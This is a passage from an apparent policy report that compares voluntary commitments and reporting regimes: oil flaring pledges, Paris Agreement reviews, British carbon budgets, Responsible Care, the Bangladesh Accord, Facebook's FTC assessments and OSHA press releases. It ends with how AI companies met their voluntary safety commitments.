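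Satellites can detect flares, which makes this pledge easier to check than most. Hans Christensen says in Chicago Booth's *Oil Companies Are Often Accused of Greenwashing. Not This Time* that flaring is a clear and well-defined measure, unlike how well a company treats its workforce. In *Environmental Commitments in the African Oil Sector*, Chang, Christensen and McKinley combined satellite readings with records of who operated each oil block in North and West Africa.

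Chang described the results on the blog of ECGI, a corporate governance research network. At blocks that companies kept, flaring fell by about 41 per cent in the three years after the companies made the pledge. A company could cheat by releasing the gas unburned, which is much worse for the climate because the gas is mostly methane. But satellite readings from 2019 to 2023 show no more methane at these blocks than at those of companies that had made no pledge.

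The reported improvement is least reliable when companies sell fields. According to the World Bank, companies report all the flaring at fields they operate and none at fields that another company operates. A company can therefore report less flaring by selling a dirty field, whatever the buyer does. Chang and colleagues found 11 sales from companies that had made the pledge to companies that had not, and flaring at those blocks rose by 153 per cent within three years. Companies that made the pledge also became less likely to win new blocks, and blocks that went to others flared about 28 per cent more than they would have otherwise.

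At the Umuechem oil field in Nigeria, satellites had detected no routine flaring for four years under Shell, Total and Eni. After the companies sold the field to a firm with no stated climate target, flaring quadrupled, according to an Environmental Defense Fund analysis described by Energy Bulletin.

In both versions of their paper, Chang and colleagues find that companies cut much more flaring than they passed on when they sold blocks. One version estimates a net cut equivalent to 58 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in Africa. The other, *Filling the Governance Gap*, gives a net cut of 43 million tonnes, with flaring down by 35 per cent at blocks that companies kept and up by 70 per cent at those they sold. The estimates clearly depend on how the researchers handle the data.

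Satellite measurements confirm the fall in flaring but don't show what caused it. Companies chose whether to sign, and some may already have been planning to capture their gas, so the researchers do not claim that the pledge caused the cuts. Worldwide, flaring has not improved significantly despite the pledges and satellite monitoring, and it reached 145 billion cubic metres in 2023, according to the Clean Air Task Force's *Flaring Accountability*. Satellites keep recording a field after it is sold, so a rule that tracked flaring by field rather than by company would catch the increases that follow a sale.

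## Whether reporting makes governments promise less

A government that expects scrutiny can protect itself by promising something easy, without falsifying figures or moving its emissions elsewhere. Its reports will then show excellent compliance but little change, as Downs and his colleagues suspected of treaties in general. But scrutiny could also push governments to promise more, whether or not they deliver. Climate policy is a good place to look for either effect because states choose their own pledges under the Paris Agreement, and Britain has also written targets into its own law.

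### The Paris reporting cycle

The states that joined the Paris Agreement share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The reporting cycle has five steps.

1. **Pledge.** Every five years a state submits a "nationally determined contribution", which sets out the cuts and other climate measures it intends to make. The treaty has a rule against backsliding, so each pledge should go further than the last.
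2. **Biennial transparency report.** Every two years the state reports its progress towards the pledge. The first of these self-reports were due at the end of 2024 and the second are due at the end of December 2026.
3. **Expert review.** Experts nominated by governments check whether the report follows the reporting rules. Other states then discuss it with the government concerned, and the treaty's secretariat publishes a summary.
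4. **Global stocktake.** Every five years the secretariat compiles national reports, scientific assessments and submissions from outside groups. Experts review the material and governments discuss it. The first stocktake ended in 2023.
5. **Next pledge.** States are supposed to take account of the stocktake when they write their next pledge.

Raiser and colleagues say the system's two main defects are the ban on judging any single state's pledge and a shortage of people and money for the reviews. They compared the system with review procedures for trade, labour, human rights and monetary policy, and concluded that review alone gives states little reason to change policy much. Campaign groups can partly make up for the ban, since they are free to call a pledge inadequate.

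The full Paris reporting cycle has barely run once. New pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, only weeks after the first transparency reports, so experts had no time to review those reports before governments wrote the pledges. There is very little evidence yet on whether Paris reporting has made pledges weaker or stronger.

### What states have promised

Most states missed the February deadline, but by October 2026 about two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges, according to UN Environment Programme (UNEP) text reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). If these countries keep their pledges in full, global emissions will fall by 5 to 8 per cent between 2025 and 2030, and by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares these reductions with the 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035 needed to keep any overshoot of 1.5°C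 as small as possible and return to that level by 2100.

Governments are also behind on the pledges they have made, but most of the gap to the 1.5°C goal comes from the pledges being too weak. UNEP estimates that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that full delivery of the pledges would lead to 2.6°C, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports. Full delivery would therefore avoid only about 0.2°C of warming and leave the world 1.1°C above the goal.

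That fits the suspicion that pledge and review produces easy promises, but it does not show that review made them easy. Deep emissions cuts are expensive, and many governments would probably have promised little under any system. The slowdown in emissions growth is also weak evidence that the treaty works. Emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, but solar and wind power also spread faster over the past decade than even optimistic forecasters expected, which may explain part of the slowdown.

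### Pledges that cost nothing

In 2016 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested pledge and review in a laboratory experiment. According to Raiser and colleagues' summary, review changed the targets that players pledged, but the players often contributed too little to meet them.

An invented game shows why pledges and contributions can differ. Five players hold 10 coins each, and every coin a player puts into a common fund pays 0.4 coins to each of the five. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 20 coins, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But a player who keeps all 10 while the other four contribute everything ends up with 26. Whatever the others do, each coin contributed costs the giver a net 0.6 coins, while a pledge costs nothing. If the other players comment on the pledges, a small pledge becomes embarrassing, and a player can easily avoid the embarrassment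 by pledging more, but contributing still costs just as much.

This evidence suggests the danger is that governments will promise more than they deliver, rather than promise less. But laboratory players don't face voters, and some political scientists expect voters to enforce governments' promises.

The political scientist Justin Melnick doubts that they will. Melnick (2025), in *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision*, builds a mathematical model in which voters follow what their leader pledges and does. Its main assumptions are these:

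- A leader chooses how much effort to put into a global good, such as cutting emissions, once before an election and once after it. People everywhere benefit from the effort, but the country's own voters pay for it.
- An "honest" leader wants what the typical voter wants. A "captured" leader also serves an interest group, such as the fossil fuel industry, so effort costs that leader more. Voters cannot tell which kind they have.
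- Before acting, the leader sends an ambitious or a modest pledge to an international organisation, which publishes it with some imprecision. Pledging is free.
- Voters see the published pledge and an imprecise measure of the results. They re-elect the leader if they think the leader at least as likely to be honest as an untried challenger.

The typical voter's payoff in each period is

A − (ω/2)a²

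where A is the effort of all countries together, a is the effort at home and ω is how costly that effort is to the voter. The voter's ideal effort is 1/ω. In one of Melnick's illustrations ω is ½, so the voter wants an effort of 2. The captured leader's cost is twice as high, which makes that leader's ideal effort 1.

Even with no treaty, both kinds of leader make more effort before the election than they would like, to look honest to voters. With the other values from the same illustration, Melnick's equations give an effort of about 2.64 for the honest leader and 1.32 for the captured one. After the election, these fall to 2 and 1.

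Adding public pledges to the model leaves the two leaders' efforts at 2.64 and 1.32, because voters learn nothing from a pledge and ignore it. If voters took an ambitious pledge as a sign of honesty, captured leaders would make one too, since pledging takes no effort. Honest leaders would then have a reason to make modest pledges to distinguish themselves, and captured leaders would have a reason to copy those as well. This would continue until both kinds of leader made ambitious pledges equally often. A more precise publisher would not help, because the pledges contain no information to pass on.

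Melnick's model therefore shows that published pledges may have no effect on what leaders do, not that scrutiny makes leaders pledge less. This result assumes that making a pledge carries no penalty in itself, and that voters use pledges only to guess a leader's type and don't mind broken promises as such. Real pledges can be awkward for leaders because campaigners and opposition parties quote them back. The model also assumes that one country's effort does not make another's more or less worthwhile, so it leaves out the reassurance Chayes and Chayes expected reports to give each state that it was not acting alone.

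The organisation in the model publishes promises but does not report progress. Melnick suggests that international bodies might do better to help voters see what their leaders have done. In the model, leaders make the most effort before an election when voters can see results fairly well, because effort wins no votes if voters see almost nothing, and a captured leader cannot pass as honest by trying a little harder if they see everything. This is an argument for reporting conduct rather than announcing targets, although Melnick does not test it with data.

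### Targets in British law

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets binding targets for ministers and requires reports on what they do to meet them. Parliament sets a legal limit on national emissions for each five-year period, called a carbon budget, about twelve years ahead. An independent committee of experts advises on the level and reports to Parliament every year on progress, and ministers must publish a response. Ministers must also prepare policies that will enable them to meet the budgets, and report on those policies to Parliament.

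The British committee is allowed to judge whether a plan is adequate, unlike the experts who review Paris reports, and Members of Parliament pay attention to its work. They arranged to question its chief executive on the latest report in September 2026, according to the notice for the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026).

Judges can also rule on the plans. In July 2022 the High Court found the government's Net Zero Strategy unlawful in a case brought by Friends of the Earth, ClientEarth and the Good Law Project. Officials had not told the minister how much they expected each policy to contribute. They had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95 per cent of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget, but the strategy laid before Parliament did not include this figure. The court ordered a new report by the end of March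 2023.

The same groups challenged the replacement and won again in May 2024, this time because the minister had assumed that every policy would deliver in full, without enough information about the risk that some would not. The government published its third attempt, the Carbon Budget and Growth Delivery Plan, on 29 October 2025. The plan is the formal report to Parliament that the Act requires, according to Beyond the Vote (2025), a site that summarises parliamentary documents.

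Both rulings were about planning and disclosure. Britain had not missed a carbon budget, and neither judge told ministers which policies to adopt or supervised the work through regular hearings. Ministers took more than three years after the first defeat to produce the current plan, and it is less ambitious in places than the one the court rejected in 2024. The Climate Change Committee (2026) found in June that the current plan projects slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings, partly because ministers had weakened policies and partly because earlier progress had been slow. Some of that change may reflect greater candour, since a government that has lost in court for assuming everything will go well has a reason to publish a less flattering forecast.

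### What ministers did with the advice

The Climate Change Committee made 43 recommendations to the UK government in 2025. Ministers replied in *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (UK Government, 2025) on the day they published the plan. The table shows what happened to five of the recommendations between that reply and the middle of 2026.

| Advice in 2025 | Ministers' answer in October 2025 | Position by June 2026 |
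|---|---|---|
| Stop connecting new homes to the gas grid | A new building standard would favour low-carbon heating | Rules made for England and Wales, starting in March 2027 |
| Set the seventh carbon budget at the advised level | Decision by June 2026 | Accepted, and passed by Parliament |
| Make electricity cheaper | Plans "in due course" | Some levies removed from bills, advice repeated |
| Start a full programme to cut emissions from public buildings | Existing grants to continue until 2027/28 | No dedicated funding to follow, advice repeated |
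| Make airlines responsible for their emissions, with limits on demand as a fallback | Net zero possible "without the need to limit demand" | Advice repeated |

The government accepted some advice, put some off and rejected some. For example, it put off its answer on removing carbon dioxide from the air. An independent review reported in October 2025, and ministers promised to respond in due course. In June 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), they were still putting off a full answer to MPs until they had responded to the review.

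Of the 43 recommendations, 29 appear again under their old numbers in the June 2026 report, which makes 47 recommendations to the UK government. The 29 are a rough measure of how much advice had not yet led to enough action. They include the seventh carbon budget, which ministers accepted at about the time the committee finished its assessment in late May. They leave out at least two recommendations, on public buildings and industrial electricity, that the committee reworded.

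The government's own tallies are less useful. In October 2023 ministers said they were "partly or fully acting" on 85 per cent of the priority recommendations, but edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* noted that most of this action was existing commitments. In the 2025 response, ministers accurately but selectively reported a 27 per cent rise in new woodland in England in 2024–25. The committee reported that planting across the United Kingdom had fallen by 25 per cent because Scotland, which runs its own forestry policy, had cut funding.

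Britain has made some progress. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only a third of the cuts needed by 2030, as the UK Government's *Accelerating to net zero* acknowledged. By 2026 the share was 44 per cent, though the committee warns against comparing its latest shares with earlier ones because it now measures against a different plan. But after adjusting for changes in how Britain counts its emissions, it found that plans with no more than some risk would cut emissions in 2030 by about 11 million tonnes more than it had expected a year earlier.

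### The law or the report

Britain has met its first three carbon budgets, and its emissions in 2025 were half their 1990 level, but causes other than the Act contributed to the fall. Power stations account for almost half of the fall since 2008, as renewables displaced coal and gas. Industrial emissions fell in 2025 largely because the blast furnaces at the Port Talbot steelworks had closed. It is hard to tell how much the Act contributed, because we can't observe what Britain's emissions would have been without it.

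A comparison within the British system gets a little closer to an answer. The same ministers answer to the same committee on targets with different legal force. British law obliges them to plan for the carbon budgets, but not to meet their 2030 pledge under the Paris Agreement. The last column shows how much of the necessary cut the Climate Change Committee thinks is covered by plans that are credible or carry only some risks.

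| Target | Binding in British law | Cut from 1990 level | 2025 plan reaches it on paper | Necessary cut covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth carbon budget, 2028–32 | Yes | 57% | Yes | 100% |
| Paris pledge for 2030 | No | 68% | No | 59% |
| Sixth carbon budget, 2033–37 | Yes | 76% | Yes | 62% |

The committee examines the 2030 pledge and the carbon budgets every year, but the pledge has fared worse, which suggests that reporting alone is not enough. Ministers published a plan that misses the pledge while saying they remain committed to it. About 17 per cent of the cuts the pledge requires are not in any plan.

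The fifth budget is a much easier target, however, which alone could explain why it is fully covered. The sixth is a better test because it calls for deeper cuts than the Paris pledge. Ministers wrote a plan that meets it, as the law requires, but nearly two fifths of the cuts depend on measures that the committee considers seriously risky or inadequate. The plan relies heavily on machines and power stations that capture carbon dioxide for permanent storage, and the committee gives 94 per cent of the expected removals one of its two lowest ratings. The sixth budget's later date also makes it easier to assume that technology will close the gap.

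The legal target seems to have given ministers a reason to produce figures that add up, but it did not ensure that the policies behind those figures would work. Parliament and the public can use the yearly report to find out whether they do. The campaigners won in court because the Act imposes a duty to plan and to report on the plan. Judges would have had much less to enforce if the report had no legal duty behind it.

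Scrutiny has not made Britain set easier targets so far. Ministers accepted a seventh carbon budget that cuts emissions by about 87 per cent, and Parliament approved it, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). This followed two defeats in court and years of critical reports. But the budget covers 2038 to 2042, when few of today's ministers are likely to be in office, so in the short run they gave up little more by accepting it than a leader does by making a pledge in Melnick's model. The signs of retreat are in the plans for the next few years, where voters would notice the cost of new boilers and cars.

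A later Parliament can also repeal the targets. *Zero sum game* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, concluded that the political consensus behind British climate policy had broken down. The Conservative Party, whose government adopted the net zero target in 2019, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act. Repeal would end both the carbon budgets and the Climate Change Committee's yearly reports, so it would not easily show which had mattered more.

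## Whether firms follow through without a penalty

Most firms that announce a voluntary commitment face no threat comparable to the lawsuit a British minister can expect for neglecting a carbon budget. Members of the UN Global Compact, whose progress reports nobody verified, did no better than other firms on the costly measures. Comparing schemes with different consequences for failure helps to show whether a sanction would have made a difference.

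### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the trade association now called the American Chemistry Council adopted a programme named Responsible Care, partly to repair the industry's reputation and partly because it expected stricter laws. Every member had to take part and follow codes of practice, one of which required continuing cuts in pollution. Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a firm that ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

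Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme, so simply comparing members with non-members would be biased against it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by predicting membership partly from conditions at a firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if companies copied cleaner equipment from one plant to another.

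In the published results, which cover 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of ordinary progress. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no average difference in most of its estimates and a rise of 7 to 9 per cent in several. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that members cut pollution more than other firms on average. Some firms may have joined for protection from regulators and campaigners, then reduced their efforts once they had it.

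The association announced in 2002 that it would require outside certification. Accredited auditors began certifying members in 2005, and every member had to pass by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), by Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna, followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change at other plants. Certification had no statistically discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018), by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. These findings do not fit the view that Responsible Care began to show results once outsiders monitored it.

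The certification criteria probably explain much of this. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado point out that certification requires a firm to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. It does not require any particular level of emissions. A chemical firm could therefore pass by keeping its management system in order, much as Power feared. The auditors in the Gujarat trial, by contrast, had to measure chimney emissions.

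The two periods are only partly comparable. The study of the early years measures whether joining the programme changed pollution, while the later one measures whether certification added anything for firms already in it. The first weights chemicals by toxicity, and the second, at least in the 2013 draft, uses total air emissions. Laws also came to cover more of the programme's original activities, from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, which left certification less to improve.

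Other features of the later study could hide a real effect. It counts plants as certified from 2005, although some firms had until 2007 to comply, and others may have prepared as soon as they heard the announcement in 2002. Both studies also rely on emissions that plants report themselves. If auditors made plants count more carefully, reported emissions could rise while actual emissions fell. These problems don't show that certification worked, and neither do the industry's own figures. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) gives a 6 per cent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 but doesn't compare members with other firms.

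### Promises to police oneself

Under EPA's Audit Policy, a firm that finds, promptly discloses and corrects its own violation avoids some or all of the punitive part of the fine. In return, the firm agrees to police itself. The government still inspects firms and can punish violations they conceal.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 complied better after committing to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

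Short and Toffel suggest that threats and inspections have different effects because a threat can crowd out a firm's own sense that it ought to comply, whereas routine inspection keeps managers attentive and reassures them that competitors cannot cheat. A simpler explanation is that a plant that volunteers under threat, unlike one that volunteers unprompted, wants to avoid the case against it. Both explanations remain possible because the data are observational and regulators do not choose at random whom to inspect or threaten.

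Either way, the promise did not replace inspections. Short and Toffel found in related work that facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or an enforcement action. *Big field, small potatoes* found that violations disclosed under the Audit Policy were typically minor compared with those that ordinary enforcement uncovered. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the policy had much the same emissions afterwards as those that did not, and formal enforcement action best predicted a fall in emissions.

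### Factory safety in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Western brands already had codes of conduct for their suppliers and paid auditors to check compliance. Auditors had visited two of the factories in the building under a European industry scheme, but their checklists did not cover structural safety. In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a Karachi factory that had received a certificate for good labour standards only weeks before.

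Such codes also had a poor record in less dramatic matters. In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause used Nike's own audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries and found that conditions at almost 80 per cent of the suppliers stayed the same or got worse over time.

In May 2013, brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*, which made the brands' promises a contract. Independent engineers inspect the factories and publish their findings, with a plan and dates for repairs. Brands must help make the repairs affordable and stop buying from any owner who refuses to carry them out after warnings, so an owner who refuses risks losing many customers at once.

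Unions can also enforce the contract against the brands. A union that thinks a brand has neglected its duties can bring a complaint to a steering committee, which must decide by majority vote within 21 days. Either side can appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country can enforce the award.

The unions used this power against two brands in 2016. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018), the tribunal ruled in September 2017 that it could hear the claims. Both brands settled within the next few months, and by June 2018 both had met the terms. IndustriALL announced that one had agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and another $300,000 to a fund for workers. The unions had argued that this brand let its suppliers leave hazards in place for too long. The tribunal kept the brands' names secret,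 so the penalty was financial, with almost no publicity.

The programme still runs under later agreements. The International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* page covers 248 brands, 1,766 factories and 2.8 million workers as of September 2026. Anyone can look up a factory there and see how much of its repair work is complete. Completion rates range from zero to 100 per cent, and many factories carry the label "behind schedule".

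The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council has carried out the inspections since 2020. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) separates repairs that the council's engineers have confirmed from a wider figure that also includes repairs factories say are ready for checking. The table shows the figures as of 30 June 2026. The first row excludes boilers, which the council counts separately.

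| Hazards found | Confirmed by engineers | Confirmed, or ready for checking |
|---|---|---|
| All fire, electrical and structural hazards (156,325) | 81% | 88% |
| Electrical | 92% | 95% |
| Structural | 74% | 78% |
| Escape routes | 75% | 89% |
| Fire alarms and detectors | 55% | 66% |
| Sprinklers and other fire suppression | 52% | 63% |
| Boilers (23,871) | 13% | 73% |

Expensive equipment lags well behind wiring. The gap for boilers is mostly a backlog of follow-up visits, which engineers only began making regularly in June 2025. In March the RMG Sustainability Council had put the confirmed share at 7 per cent. Until the engineers catch up, the boiler figure is close to a self-report.

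The headline rate has hardly moved for years. An earlier Accord report, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also gave 81 per cent. That figure covered only faults from the first inspections, and it included repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet verified. Engineers have since added more than 60,000 new findings, and new factories keep joining. The number of factories that have finished every repair from their first inspection is easier to follow. Owners should have finished most of those repairs long ago. At the time of the earlier report, 107 factories had finished them all. The number had reached 665, out of about 1,800, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*, which used data to the end of 2025.

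*Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements*, from the campaign group Global Labor Justice, reports that deaths from garment factory fires and collapses have fallen by more than 95 per cent since the Accord began. But that comparison starts with the worst year on record, so it would show a steep fall with or without the Accord, and it has no similar country without an Accord as a control. The repairs are better evidence of follow-through, because engineers confirmed them one by one. Danger also remains. In September 2026 a gas cylinder exploded and started a fire at a textile factory in Ashulia, outside Dhaka.

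In *Legal sanction, international organisations and the Bangladesh Accord*, Croucher, Houssart and colleagues (2018) call the Accord's legal basis, which let unions take brands to binding arbitration, the crucial element in its success. The results of a rival scheme suggest some caution. North American brands set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which covered about 600 factories and gave unions no comparable right to arbitration. Like the Accord's members, Alliance brands sent in engineers and stopped buying from factories that refused to make repairs. When the Alliance closed in 2018, its factories had completed about 90 per cent of their planned repairs, according to The Financial Express. The Alliance measured its own progress and had fewer factories to handle than the Accord, so this figure does not show that it was the better scheme. But owners in both schemes stood to lose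 their buyers, and that threat probably drove much of the repair work.

Arbitration seems to matter more for holding the brands to their commitments over many years. The Alliance closed after five years and passed its factories to a government programme, while the Accord's brands and unions have renewed their contract several times. But Global Labor Justice, which wants more such agreements, considers the arbitration too expensive, slow and secretive.

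Factory owners take the commercial threat seriously. Mohammad Hatem, who heads a knitwear manufacturers' association and sits on the council's board, complained to The Financial Express that one of the country's largest knitwear groups had gone more than a year without orders from a buyer because its audits were incomplete. He also blamed understaffed inspectors for delays and said they kept adding new faults. The board, on which owners hold a third of the seats, recently decided that inspectors may not add findings after the third visit. Owners may have a fair complaint about changing demands, but faults that appear later could go unrecorded under the rule. By the newspaper's count, 800 to 1,000 factories belong to neither of the main owners' associations, and no scheme inspected them.

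### Facebook's privacy assessments

Both clothing brands settled within a year and a half of the unions filing claims against them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business conduct, took much longer with Facebook. In 2011 it accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. The resulting order became final in August 2012 and carried no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. Facebook had to run a privacy programme and pay an outside professional to assess it, first after six months and then every two years for twenty years. Facebook could face heavy civil penalties if it broke the order.

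Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded in its assessment for the two years to February 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, held data on Facebook users collected through a personality quiz app. Roughly 300,000 people had installed the app, but it also gathered information about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. The published version of the assessment, with large parts blacked out, contained no sign of this. The public learned the scale from journalists in March 2018.

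In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" Under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray explained how an assessor could miss so much. The orders require an assessment, which in accounting can rest on management's statements about itself. The assessor may test only whether the company has the controls it describes, not whether they protect anybody. The reporting duty therefore produced regular reports from a reputable outsider for years, and the regulator did not act on them.

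In July 2019 the commission alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion. That was about 9 per cent of its revenue in the previous year and by far the largest privacy penalty to that date. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020. It also changed the reports:

- The assessor must reach conclusions from its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's word, and the FTC must approve its appointment.
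- Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the company's compliance officers must each certify compliance every quarter. A false certificate exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties.
- A committee of independent directors oversees privacy, and Zuckerberg alone cannot dismiss its members.
- The company must tell the commission within 30 days when it confirms a breach that affects 500 or more users.

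Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company free to collect and sell access to people's attention as before and shielded executives from liability for past conduct. Facebook's shares rose on the day newspapers first reported the sum, which suggests investors had feared worse.

The new assessments seem to contain more criticism. In 2023 the commission proposed stricter terms, including a ban on making money from the data of users under 18, and cited gaps and weaknesses that the independent assessor had found in the privacy programme. The company, by then called Meta, contested the proposal. The commission had an interest in stressing these findings, but it had no comparable ones to cite under the old order.

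### Publicity as a penalty

Companies that dropped their 2020 emissions targets faced no fines and received hardly any newspaper coverage. By contrast, the US workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), began issuing press releases in 2009 when an inspection led to a penalty above a set level, usually $40,000. Local papers and trade journals often picked up the story.

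Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) measured the effect of the press releases by comparing workplaces just above and just below the penalty cut-off for issuing them. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but only the first appeared in a press release. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that workplaces on either side of the cut-off are otherwise alike and that inspectors do not adjust penalties to move cases across it, but it does not assume parallel trends.

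Johnson looked at neighbouring employers in the same industry because the press releases were meant to deter others. After a press release about one workplace, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at these neighbours within five kilometres than at neighbours of workplaces that fell just short of the cut-off for a release. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as it got from one press release.

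Johnson's evidence suggests that neighbouring employers responded to pressure from workers, who can leave, organise or bargain harder when they learn that an employer is dangerous. Some of the estimated effect may still reflect fear of fines, since employers may have learned from the news that OSHA was issuing large ones. The publicity was also unusually forceful because, unlike a company's own sustainability report, the press release gave facts verified by a government inspector and named one employer, in one town, to people who might work there.

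### The kind of cost that matters

The size of a penalty seems to matter less than the chance that it will come soon. If Facebook's managers in 2012 had put the odds of a $5 billion penalty at one in twenty, the expected cost would have been $250 million, payable years later by a company whose yearly revenue reached nearly $56 billion by 2018. A Bangladeshi factory owner with a missing fire door faces a much smaller loss in dollars, but engineers are likely to find the problem, and buyers may leave within the year.

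The penalty does not have to come from the state. Lost orders and discontented workers can hurt a firm more than a fine, and the Accord shows that companies and unions can create a penalty by contract where the law has none. Firms will rarely volunteer for one. The brands signed the Accord in the weeks after Rana Plaza, when refusing would also have hurt them.

The penalty also has to depend on the hazard itself. A chemical firm could lose its certificate over its management system, so it had reason to maintain that system, but its emissions continued much as before. OSHA's inspectors and the Accord's engineers, by contrast, checked machines, wiring and exits.

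A heavier penalty for missing a target gives a firm more reason to hide the failure. If readers learn of missed targets only from the firm's own admission, the heavier penalty will mostly discourage disclosure. EPA's Audit Policy addresses this by setting lower penalties for violations that firms disclose than for those that inspectors find. The reduction encourages disclosure only if inspections continue, and Short and Toffel found that firms kept their word under the same condition.

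## What AI companies have done with their voluntary safety commitments

Inspectors in Bangladesh and America got results because they could find faults that firms had not reported and penalise the firms for them. The safety commitments that AI companies made from 2023 onwards came with no inspectors or fines. People who think publication is enough would expect the commitments to work anyway, since a few companies dominate the field, their staff read one another's safety documents, and a company with a poor record may lose researchers to its rivals. Sceptics would expect companies to take credit for a promise when they make it, then report on the easy parts and weaken the harder ones as they come due. Supporters of supervision would expect companies to keep their commitments mainly where outsiders can see their internal systems.

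### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models can do, helping people recognise AI-generated audio and images, and protecting unreleased *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The companies had no duty to file progress reports.

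Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

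These scores measure disclosure. A company that keeps its weights on machines from which no employee can copy them would score zero if, on its security team's advice, it published nothing about this. A company that published four pages on access controls would score well even if its engineers routinely bypassed them. Companies also have a better reason for secrecy about security than about other matters, because details can help a thief. But a company could publish an outside auditor's verdict without the details, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

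The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to test GPT-4 before the White House asked for this, so part of its 83 per cent score probably reflects what it would have done anyway.

### The election accord

In February 2024 a group of technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Ten months later the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, wrote to ask the signatories what each had done towards every numbered commitment. It also asked those that had made the White House commitments what they had done towards them. It planned to judge the companies on their written answers, so its assessment would rely on self-reports.

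The replies in *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th* (Schrantz, 2025) are hard to compare. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, answered within hours and pointed to an update it had published in October. The chip designer Arm sent one paragraph about technical standards for tracing where digital content comes from. Amazon replied twelve days after the deadline, describing its general work on responsible AI without mentioning elections. Google went through the White House commitments one by one, but for the election accord it mostly referred the centre to an existing update.

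Google cited its own security framework and an industry coalition when explaining how it protects model weights. Amazon wrote about encrypting customers' data instead of protecting weights. Readers can't judge from either answer how hard the weights are to steal. A fixed questionnaire would have helped, as it did when Germany made companies answer set questions about human rights.

### Seoul and Hiroshima

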